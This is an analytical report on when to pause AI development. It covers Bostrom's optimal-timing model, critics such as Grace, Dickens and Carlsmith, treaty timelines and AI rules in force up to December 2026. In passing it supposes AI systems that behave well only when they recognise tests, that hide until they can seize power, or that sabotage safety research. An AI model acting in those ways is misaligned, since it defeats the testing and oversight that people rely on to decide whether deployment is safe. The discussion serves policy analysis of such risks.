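### How long to wait for safer AI

In a simplified example, research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.5% of people die each year while they wait (one in 40, so they would live another 40 years on average). The example ignores the years people live before the launch, which are few compared with 1,400. Another year's delay is then worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than 2.5% of its current value.

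If the risk starts at 50%, a year's delay lowers it to 45%. The chance of survival rises from 50% to 55%, a proportional gain of 10%, so waiting is worthwhile. After nine years the risk is down to 19.4%. A tenth year would raise the chance of survival from 80.6% to 82.6%, a proportional gain of only 2.4%, so launching is then the better choice. If the risk starts at 5%, the first year's delay raises the chance of survival by only 0.5%, and the best choice is to launch immediately.

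Bostrom's exact formula also counts the years before the launch and treats progress as continuous. If the risk today is p₀, it falls at a continuous rate r, and the yearly death rates before and after the launch are m₀ and m₁, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. For the example with a 50% risk it gives 9.4 years. These are more of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one misprint corrected:

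| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

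Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Very fast research is soon finished, and if research is very slow, waiting achieves little while people die in the meantime. The same logic leads to the uncomfortable result in the top row, where research can't reduce a 95% risk at all and people live longer on average if someone launches immediately.

The assumed death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. This rate is lower because most people alive today are decades from death. At 0.75%, if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 7%, instead of 20%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the error is smaller for waits of several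 decades. But most of the pauses Bostrom considered last less than ten years, and for those his tables understate how long it is worth waiting.

### What a future year is worth

In the basic calculation, a year of life in the 35th century counts as much as one lived next year. Bostrom then relaxed this assumption in three steps. The table shows their combined effect when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The last column, derived from his formulas, gives the break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching.

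| Assumptions | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk | Wait at 80% risk | Break-even risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| Each later year counts 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| Life is also twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| Extra years also add less and less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

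Many people value benefits less the further off they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. Discounting reduces the potential gain far more than the potential loss, so the break-even risk falls by more than half. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing distant years of life as much as near ones.

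**Quality of life.** If life after the launch is twice as good, people have more to gain and should launch sooner. But with the 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, it is worth waiting to reduce a risk above 34% even if life afterwards is infinitely good, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. A large enough improvement in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life sooner. At a 50% risk, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if quality stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if quality doubles.

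**Diminishing value.** Few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Bostrom allowed for this by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that length makes a life about 1.7 times as valuable, so the bet is worth taking only with at least a 60% chance of winning. This adjustment makes people more cautious but doesn't change the waiting times much.

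Even with all three adjustments, the best plans in the model carry large risks. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to wait 8.4 years and launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If research halved the risk each year, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 4%.

### Priority for the worst off

People have different interests in the timing. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, whereas a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People in misery also have less to lose if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom therefore argued that prioritarians, who give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, should usually favour an earlier launch than the tables show. He added that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger, so he did not think their youth was a reason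 to wait.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Priority for the worst off favours speed if old people are unlucky to have few years left, but delay if they are lucky to have had many already. Bostrom thought the second view implausible. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, and there is only one dose. It is hard to see why the 10-year-old should have the stronger claim just for having lived less.

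The biggest challenge is what Bostrom called the "full cup" view, that a life of about 70 years is complete and more years add little. On that view superintelligence offers much less, and a failed launch is worst for the young, so the best time to launch is considerably later. Bostrom replied that extra years seem unappealing now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it provides little evidence about whether they would risk everyone else's lives for a cure.

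### Why the pause comes at AGI

Bostrom's simpler model assumes that safety research progresses at a constant rate. His fuller model divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment, during which developers delay the final scale-up.

In Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once AGI exists, they can run experiments on the real system under controlled conditions, watch how it fails as they slowly increase its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expected a burst of progress, which he called a "safety windfall", and then diminishing returns as researchers finished the easier work. He divided Phase 2 into four stages:

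| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk at AGI that remains at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years (3.6 months) | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

A short pause does so well in the model because nearly half the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years, and much less disappears over the next five. The next table shows the best pause length with all three adjustments to the value of future years. The percentages at the top are the risk if someone could launch today, before any further safety work. The ordinary rate of progress applies both before AGI and in stage 2c.

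| AGI is ready | Ordinary yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Now | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| In 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
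| In 20 years | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same few pause lengths recur because safety research slows down at those points. Pauses are shorter when AGI is further off, since researchers have already reduced the risk by the time it arrives. Forecasts in late 2026 put AGI much closer than ten years away, so the upper rows are the most relevant. If AGI were ready now with a 50% risk of extinction and ordinary progress of 5% a year, the model's best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch with the risk at 26%.

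In Bostrom's model, people should speed up the development of AGI if they can, as long as the risk is low or moderate. Suppose AGI is due in five years, the risk today is 20%, and ordinary progress is 10% a year. Without acceleration, the best time to launch is after 5.3 years, when the risk is about 8%. If developers could build AGI immediately, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10%. The launch would come four years earlier, with about two percentage points more risk. If the risk today is 80%, accelerating is no longer worthwhile.

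Bostrom thought that in practice people could affect the length of the pause more easily than the arrival date of AGI. The length depends on the decisions of a few company leaders or officials, while the arrival date depends on technical difficulty and competition.

### Tests and changing death rates

The best length of a pause also depends on what researchers learn during it. In one version of the model, they initially consider seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its actual risk at that time. If AGI already existed, the first test would come after about ten weeks, when the average estimate had fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass would lower the estimate to 24%, and a failure would raise it to 64%.

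With tests, the best plan is to choose the launch date based on the results instead of fixing it in advance. When AGI is five years off and ordinary progress is 5% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. When AGI is ready now and ordinary progress is 10% a year, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow an early launch, and the average risk rises slightly. Bostrom noted that tests are useful only if the people in charge act on them. Tests could even do harm if a dangerous system recognised them and behaved well, because developers would see a string of passes and launch too early.

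Death rates might also change around the time AGI arrives. If new weapons or a war doubled them, more people would die during a pause, so it should usually be shorter. If medicine cured ageing without superintelligence, people could wait longer. Assuming AGI is ready now, the risk is 80% and ordinary progress is 5% a year, such a cure would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years.

In the online discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that Bostrom had never estimated how likely a cure for ageing was, although Bostrom admitted that one could delay the best launch date considerably. Others suggested cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer, but said that few people sign up for cryonics and that research on ageing had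 moved slowly. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, which he saw as another reason to pause late. The critic was right that the main results rest on the unstated assumption that there will be no such cure. If developers used an AGI for medical research during a pause, the pause might do much less harm.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom stressed that nobody can simply choose a launch date, and that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. He listed the following dangers:

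- The pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people are less willing to pause when it would help.
- Badly designed rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the serious risks.
- Development continues in secret, or moves to less careful companies and less cooperative countries.
- An exemption for national security pushes AI work into the military, where there is less oversight and more danger of a coup.
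- Governments ignore the calls for a pause, no disaster follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance and intensifies the race.
- Countries that agree to pause cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The pause causes a recession, and people who expect less from the future fight harder over what they have.
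- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and other dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- Enforcement requires a powerful control apparatus, which pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI jumps ahead when the pause ends, or dangerous AI eventually runs on ordinary computers.
- The campaign drives some people to extremism or violence and polarises the debate.
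- AI companies and officials close ranks against the campaign, and safety researchers lose money and influence.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, and the benefits of superintelligence never arrive.

A participant in the online discussion objected that many of the dangers Bostrom lists involve a pause that fails, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. MIRI's draft treaty tries to do that. But governments can't be sure a pause will succeed, so Bostrom was right to count the failures. His list is less useful for deciding between an early pause and a late one, because most of its dangers apply to both. Countries could also cheat on a pause at AGI, and they would have more to gain by cheating because they would already have AGI.

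Bostrom gave two reasons why a pause might never end. People often put off something unpleasant whenever the moment comes, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. The people in charge of the launch may also usually be neither very old nor very ill, so each new group can comfortably wait a few more decades. Another participant thought the model would lead to endless delay, because each generation could repeat the calculation and wait again. That objection fails as long as safety research makes progress, because the risk keeps falling until it reaches the fixed level that triggers a launch under the formula.

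The dangers also depend on who pauses. Bostrom preferred that a leading developer use up its own lead by pausing. This needs no new authority, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but carries more risk of bureaucracy, military control and permanence. He thought a moratorium that officials adopted for practical reasons would be easier to lift than one that grew out of a mass movement against AI. An international ban with good verification could avoid a shift to secret military projects, but it would be the hardest to end because AI development could not continue anywhere else. He suggested that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that the biggest data centres were idle.

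Bostrom put the leader's advantage in early 2026 at a few months. In his model, a lead of three or four months would be enough to complete stage 2a, which would remove about 30% of the risk. Stage 2b would take a year and require rivals to cooperate. After the first few months, a pause at AGI is therefore not really an alternative to an international agreement.

### Future generations

The most common objection in the discussion concerned the people Bostrom left out. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "deeply sociopathic" to base society's decisions on a view that is indifferent to extinction as long as people now alive do well. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for any slim chance of immortality. Habryka also complained that the paper moved from conditional claims to unconditional ones, such as saying that surgery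 is "the appropriate analogy".

Bostrom answered that he didn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but thought it deserved some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several ethical theories share power. He added that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, and leave large debts to later generations. Habryka replied that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Both were right about how governments behave, but Habryka's distinction matters more here because even a small concern for future people changes the answer.

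One participant tested this by rerunning the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that fell by a tenth each year, the best launch time moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Life expectancy would still be over 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Launching immediately was no longer best in any scenario, and every delay grew by at least four years.

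From a fully impersonal stance, individual deaths no longer matter much to the calculation, since other people are born. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Bostrom cited a 2021 model of this kind by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety equals that background risk. In the simplified example above, replacing the 2.5% death rate with a background risk of 0.7% a year, roughly the guess in Astral Codex Ten, lengthens the wait from 9 to about 19 years. At 0.1% a year, the wait would be 37 years.

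### Consent

Jan Kulveit, another participant, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He said they also want their children to do well, want the world to continue, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

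Kulveit also thought that the surgery comparison left out the patient's right to decide. Bostrom said that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final choice. But a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's. In a reply to Bostrom, the statistician Olle Haggstrom considered the possible defence that people are confused about what they want, and that an early launch would serve their true preferences. He called this paternalism, did not favour a kind that offers radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone, and insisted on informed consent.

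It is unclear what consent would require. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would let one person deny the treatment to all the dying people who wanted it, while requiring only a majority would let that majority gamble with everyone else's lives. Even the majority standard is a problem for Bostrom's numbers, because most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's polling wanted proof of safety first, and a launch with a 20% risk of extinction would not meet that condition.

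### Deaths as a share of the population

In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One participant pointed out that the simple rule then treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second launch monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild, so the first must be at least as bad.

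Bostrom replied that the simple rule leaves out how benefits are distributed, and that his later models include more factors. He said there may also be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. Some people also care about unequal results, and a world in which a few survivors live for centuries is extremely unequal. His answers are reasonable, but he concedes the main point. If the second offer is wrong because of rights or fairness, life expectancy alone can't settle whether a launch is right, and the later models still add up years of life without accounting for either.

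The footnote also supports Bostrom's case in one respect. A superintelligence that escaped human control might not kill everyone, so the tolerable risk of losing control could be higher than the tolerable risk of extinction. Another participant answered that survival could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude for ever. Bostrom's models don't include such an outcome. Adding one would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps by a lot, because medicine that extends good lives could also extend terrible ones.

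### The assumed rate of safety progress

Nobody knows how dangerous a launch would be today or how quickly research reduces the danger, and the best pause depends heavily on both. Suppose AGI is ready now with a 50% risk, and all three adjustments to the value of future years apply. If research cuts the risk by 10% every year, the best wait is 8.4 years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to wait 4.4 years and launch with a 48% risk. If research makes no progress, it is best to launch now. With the windfall, the best wait is 1.3 or 4.1 years, depending on the ordinary rate. Bostrom asked readers not to dwell on the exact numbers and wrote that his analysis did not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to cite it loosely in favour of acceleration anyway.

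Bostrom's case for AGI as the best place to pause also depends on the windfall, which he assumed. His argument for it is plausible, since researchers learn more from a real system than from guesses about one. But he also assumed that the designs behind AGI would stay unknown until it arrived. If AGI turns out to be a somewhat better version of the models of late 2026, researchers could get much of the windfall by studying those models, and a pause shortly before AGI would be nearly as productive as one just after it. The earlier pause would also be safer if developers can't reliably hold back an AGI once they have it, as critics of his plan argued later that year.

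## Mid-2026: the case that a pause at human level would come too late

Bostrom's case for pausing at AGI assumes that people will be able to stop then. Two writers challenged that assumption in the summer of 2026. Katja Grace published a short argument for pausing as soon as possible, and Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, added reasons to think waiting would make a pause harder.

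### Grace's answers to the reasons for waiting

Grace often heard people say that they would support a pause, but not yet. One reason they gave was that pausing at the last possible moment would give safety researchers the most advanced AI to work with. Grace didn't deny that better AI would help, but she answered that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment, because a halt takes time to arrange and AI keeps getting more dangerous in the meantime. Recent forecasts support her point. If a halt takes a year to arrange, governments have to start a year before the danger, but Lifland and colleagues moved their dates for automated AI research by more than a year in a single autumn.

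People also talked as if there were a limited stock of "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, which an early pause would waste. Grace thought pausing once would make it much easier to pause again. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a working one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind the rules and agencies needed for the next one. She didn't want governments to attempt their first pause when everything depended on it.

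Others feared that if governments paused AI at great economic cost and no danger appeared, voters might turn against every kind of AI safety measure. Grace replied that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, and that people would demand more control once they saw institutions exercising it. One reader doubted that the public dislikes AI so much, since AI apps have topped the download charts for years. But people can use a chatbot and still want companies to stop building stronger ones, and a halt to training would let them keep the chatbot.

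The last reason for waiting was that today's models aren't dangerous. Grace thought some of them were, to some degree, and that nobody could tell how dangerous the next ones would be. By the time everyone is sure, it will be very late to start arranging a pause. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show when to pause, because it would have applied equally to the models of 2023. A participant in another discussion thought a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

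### The Covid comparison

Readers disagreed most about Grace's claim that doing something once makes it easier to do again. A critic gave Covid as a counterexample. Before 2020, most people presumably agreed that a pandemic could justify drastic measures. Then lockdowns disrupted their lives, and opposition grew, with years to organise. The critic thought that scientists had learned a lot from the pandemic but that the public might now be less willing to accept such measures.

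Grace's defenders answered that a deadlier virus would frighten people into acting again, and that any AI that made a second pause necessary would be more dangerous than the AI that prompted the first. They also pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced vaccines very quickly, as a possible model for next time. Most people would hardly notice a halt to AI research, unlike the lockdowns.

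The Covid case suggests that practice makes a government better able to act but doesn't necessarily make the public more willing to let it. Even an unpopular first AI pause would leave behind chip registers and trained inspectors. Whether voters accepted a second pause would depend on whether they thought the first had been worthwhile, which is hard to show when success means that nothing happened. One reader put the odds that an early pause would help a later one at about 50–50. The odds would probably be better for a pause with a specific purpose, such as testing inspection equipment or finishing a particular set of safety experiments, because people could check whether it had achieved anything.

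### Why stopping may be harder at human level

Dickens accepted that an early pause would be hard to arrange, but argued that a pause at human level would be even harder. His first reason was that AI able to replace workers would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby hard against a halt and governments would be tempted to let them continue.

After a halt at AGI, companies could still sell the AGI they had, so they would lose only the extra profit from going further, though that could be a lot. If several companies had to stop at about the same level, competition would push their prices down, and investors who had paid for years of future growth would lose heavily. Listing the companies on the stock market would probably make a pause harder, because many more people would own shares that fell when development stopped.

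Dickens also expected AI to speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. AI improves fastest at tasks with clear measures of success, such as coding and mathematics, and has improved less at writing and philosophy. Safety research includes questions that nobody knows how to score, such as what an AI is really trying to do. A participant in another discussion said AI could slow progress in fields where success is hard to measure by producing convincing arguments for bad ideas. Someone else expected AI to help philosophy more than the experimental sciences, because philosophy doesn't have to wait for laboratory results.

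If everyone obeyed a pause, it wouldn't matter much that AI was better at capability research, because nobody would be using it for that. It would matter before the pause, when AI might improve faster than anyone learns to control it, and it would help anyone who cheated during the pause. Dickens wrote that if one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will have much more trouble finding it. One person in a garage still couldn't train a large model, which needs a lot of chips, but may be able to find better algorithms that reduce the number of chips needed.

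Dickens next considered developers who plan to get ahead and then use their lead for last-minute safety work. When the time comes, he argued, pausing will certainly reduce their profits and may not stop a competitor from building the dangerous system, while continuing will carry only an uncertain risk of disaster. He could not imagine company leaders judging that risk rationally when they had so much to gain from believing it was small.

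Finally, he thought it unwise to plan for a pause after such a large change. Nobody knows what society will look like once AI can do most jobs faster and more cheaply than people. One of Grace's readers suggested that AI might by then be able to flood the internet with persuasive articles against a pause. Unpredictable changes could also make a pause easier, so this argument favours acting early only if today's conditions are reasonably good for a pause. People who think a pause is politically impossible today have less to lose by waiting.

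Dickens himself suggested that if AI takes people's jobs, the public may become angry enough to outweigh the economic pressure to continue. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, also expected political will to change, perhaps dramatically, as AI affected more people's lives. But the anger might come too late. AI companies can automate their own research before most other employers have replaced anyone, so the transition to superintelligence could be well under way before unemployment rises much. People who lose their jobs may also ask for compensation or limits on where companies use AI, neither of which would stop anyone from training a more capable model.

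### How much better AI is worth

The best argument for waiting is still that advanced AI could do most of the safety research. One participant in an online discussion about how to run a pause argued that, in that case, good management would matter more than length, and preferred one year under a careful safety researcher to three under an average company leader. The participant imagined models that sped up research 10, 20 and 40 times but carried increasing risks of catastrophe. The last three columns of the table follow from those invented figures.

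| Speed-up | Risk per year of use | Research done in a one-year pause | Time to do 100 years of research | Total risk over that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 10 years | 10 years | 2% |
| 20 times | 1% | 20 years | 5 years | 5% |
| 40 times | 5% | 40 years | 2.5 years | 12% |

If the pause can last only a year, the most capable model does four times as much research as the least capable one, which may be worth the extra risk. If it can last ten years, the least capable model does the same work as the most capable one at a sixth of the risk. Bostrom would also count the people who die of other causes while they wait. With his assumed death rate of 2.5% a year, a person's total chance of dying before the research is finished is about 24% with the least capable model, 16% with the middle one and 17% with the most capable. At today's actual rate of about 0.75%, the figures are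 9%, 8% and 14%. The middle model does best at both rates, while the worst choice is the least capable model at Bostrom's rate and the most capable one at today's.

Another participant thought AI might become dangerous before it had even doubled the speed of the most important safety research, in which case waiting for better AI help would be a mistake. The first participant replied that models were improving faster at research than at sabotage, but admitted that nobody had good tests of whether a model was trustworthy.

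### What would stop, and how quickly

Some readers complained that Grace never said what she meant by a pause. It could be a cap on the size of training runs, a national moratorium on new data centres or something else, and any pause governments adopted might exempt intelligence agencies. One defender read her as asking people who already favoured some later pause why they wouldn't support the same one now. That is a fair challenge to those people, but a government needs a definition it can enforce. Another reader thought a pause would be politically impossible unless its supporters also said what would end it.

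Another objection was that governments can act faster than Grace assumed. The US government had just shown that it could intervene by restricting new models in June 2026. One reader argued that if the government became frightened enough, it could order the largest American companies to stop development and get most of the benefit of a pause while officials worked out the details. Persuading China would take longer, but probably not long enough for China to catch up.

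The June restrictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they limited who could use the models but let companies keep developing new ones. Stopping only the release of models may even reduce safety, since outside researchers can no longer examine what companies are building. But the reader was probably right that an order to stop development could work quickly, since only a few companies are near the frontier and they depend on large data centres that are hard to hide.

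Alarming the government in time may be harder. An emergency order depends on a warning shot, and an AI that wanted to seize power would have good reason to hide until it was sure of success. Others thought there had already been many small warning shots, and expected bigger ones as companies gave AI agents more to do. Without an emergency, supporters of a pause would have to persuade voters and legislators first, which could take years. The reader who thought a halt could be quick agreed, and wanted people to start building support immediately.

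### One developer, one country or all major states

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different kinds of pause. Carlsmith distinguished between a developer that slows down alone, regulation that binds all the companies in a country, and restraint among several countries. The table gives a rough judgement of how much weight each argument has in each case.

| Argument | One developer | One country | All major states |
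|---|---|---|---|
| **For waiting** | | | |
| Better AI would help safety research | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| A pause uses up a limited resource | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| An early pause could discredit a later one | Weak | Strong | Moderate |
| **For pausing early** | | | |
| A halt takes a long time to arrange | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| More money is at stake at human level | Strong | Strong | Strong |
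| Secret projects become harder to find | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Developers misjudge their own risks | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Society may change beyond prediction | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

**One developer.** A company that pauses alone needs nobody's agreement, and secret work by rivals doesn't matter because they can continue openly. The company can use its lead only once, so the 2023 case for a late, "surgical" pause still applies. But that plan relies on the judgement that Dickens trusted least. Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind, now part of Google, had promised to use their leads this way, and found some of these promises more believable than others. An assessment cited in *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had kept an average of 53% of their voluntary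 commitments to the White House.

Carlsmith also discussed a company that drops out of the race, either because it refuses to risk causing a catastrophe itself or because it hopes others will follow. Such a company would not have to decide when to use a lead, so it would have no reason to wait for AGI before stopping. It could keep doing safety research and publish the results, but it could not control what the remaining companies built.

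A national regulator can correct some of the developers' bias. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about requiring companies to convince an independent agency that their next model is safe, much as aircraft makers do. The agency wouldn't build AI, so it would have no product to protect. Some companies might break the law in secret, but he expected serious enforcement to deter most of them.

A country's lead still limits how long it can pause. Carlsmith worried that democracies could lose their advantage to authoritarian states, and a pause that let China catch up before anyone saw a danger would be the kind most likely to discredit the idea. If a country is sure that nobody will join it, waiting to pause makes sense for the same reason as it does for a single company, but it may not if pausing could bring other countries into negotiations. One of Grace's readers suggested that the United States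 could stop first and threaten to resume if China refused to negotiate, which is possible only while the United States still has a lead.

If all major states join a pause and every serious competitor stops, it makes little sense to treat pausing time as a limited stock. One reader pointed out that people who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually mean a unilateral pause. A longer pause also gives weaker models time to do the research, so there is less reason to wait for stronger ones. The main limit on the pause's length is secret projects. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

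If AI made algorithms improve three times as fast, those times would fall to about nine and eighteen months. A ban would slow the research, since experiments also need chips, but a pause at AGI would probably still be harder to maintain than an earlier one. Carlsmith thought controls on computing power could work for at least a few years but doubted they could last for decades.

An international pause would also be hard to end. Before approving a more advanced model, an international body would have to examine how its developer built it. The United States would expect Chinese members of that body to pass its secrets home, where they might help a secret project, and China would have the same fear about Americans. Carlsmith saw no easy solution and thought this problem might prevent an agreement. It gets worse with time, because the secrets behind an AGI would be far more valuable than those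 behind today's models.

### Treaty time and the time after AGI

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, Oliver Guest (2023) considered a US-China agreement to ban dangerous training runs. He estimated that negotiations would finish about four years after a "risk awareness moment", the point at which leaders are worried enough to consider extreme measures. He gave a 70% chance that the agreement could come into force within another six months. The estimate is only one researcher's judgement, but it is well within the range of times that the successful nuclear negotiations took.

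Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that, at the pace they had measured, coding would be fully automated in late 2027 and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. If leaders became alarmed only once coding was fully automated, Guest's agreement would come into force in the first half of 2032, nearly three years after superintelligence. For the agreement to be in force by late 2027, leaders would have had to become alarmed by the spring of 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its open letter.

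Some people now expect even less time. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, said that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He wanted a pause until security and methods for controlling AI were much better. Many others are sceptical of such short forecasts, but Guest's four and a half years would be too long even if the transition took twice as long as Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated.

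Even after negotiations succeed, a treaty may never be ratified. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements to see why some countries sign but don't ratify. Neither stricter verification nor rules for settling disputes seemed to discourage ratification. From individual cases and earlier research, they concluded that domestic politics was probably the main obstacle. The US Senate, for example, has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The longer ratification takes, the more likely a new government is to abandon the treaty. Presidents can avoid the Senate by making a political agreement instead, as with the Iran nuclear deal, but the next president can leave just as easily, as Trump did.

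These delays affect both sides. Dickens admitted in a footnote that by the time governments had the necessary support and policies, pausing "as soon as possible" might already mean pausing at human level. Someone who wants to stop at AGI therefore has almost as much reason to start negotiating now as someone who wants to stop today. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against merely preparing to stop later, because the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late.

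Governments could save time by stopping in stages. The United States could order its own companies to halt, then agree with China to keep the largest data centres idle while the two countries negotiated a full treaty. But the American halt would last only as long as the American lead, which Bostrom put at a few months in early 2026, so the temporary agreement would have to be ready before that lead ran out. Negotiators would need a draft, and inspectors would need access to the main sites, before the United States ordered the halt.

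## 2024 to December 2026: what governments have required as AI approached human level

An American order to halt development, followed by talks with China, would go well beyond anything a government has done. By December 2026 the European Union, China and California had binding rules in force for advanced AI, New York's were about to take effect, and the US government had twice kept a company's best models from most of its customers. These measures govern how companies test, document and release AI, but none limits how capable the AI may be.

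### Binding rules for the largest models

| Rules | What they cover | Highest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to developers with over $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
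| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in China, with no compute threshold | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. In 2023 Aguirre proposed almost the same number as a limit that no training run should exceed, whereas the Act uses it only as the threshold for these extra duties.

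The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. But the Act exempts research and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. A model that a company uses only for its own research may therefore be exempt.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply, goes a little further. Its signatories promise to assess a model's systemic risks, including loss of control, and to continue developing it only if they judge those risks acceptable. But each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and Meta refused to sign.

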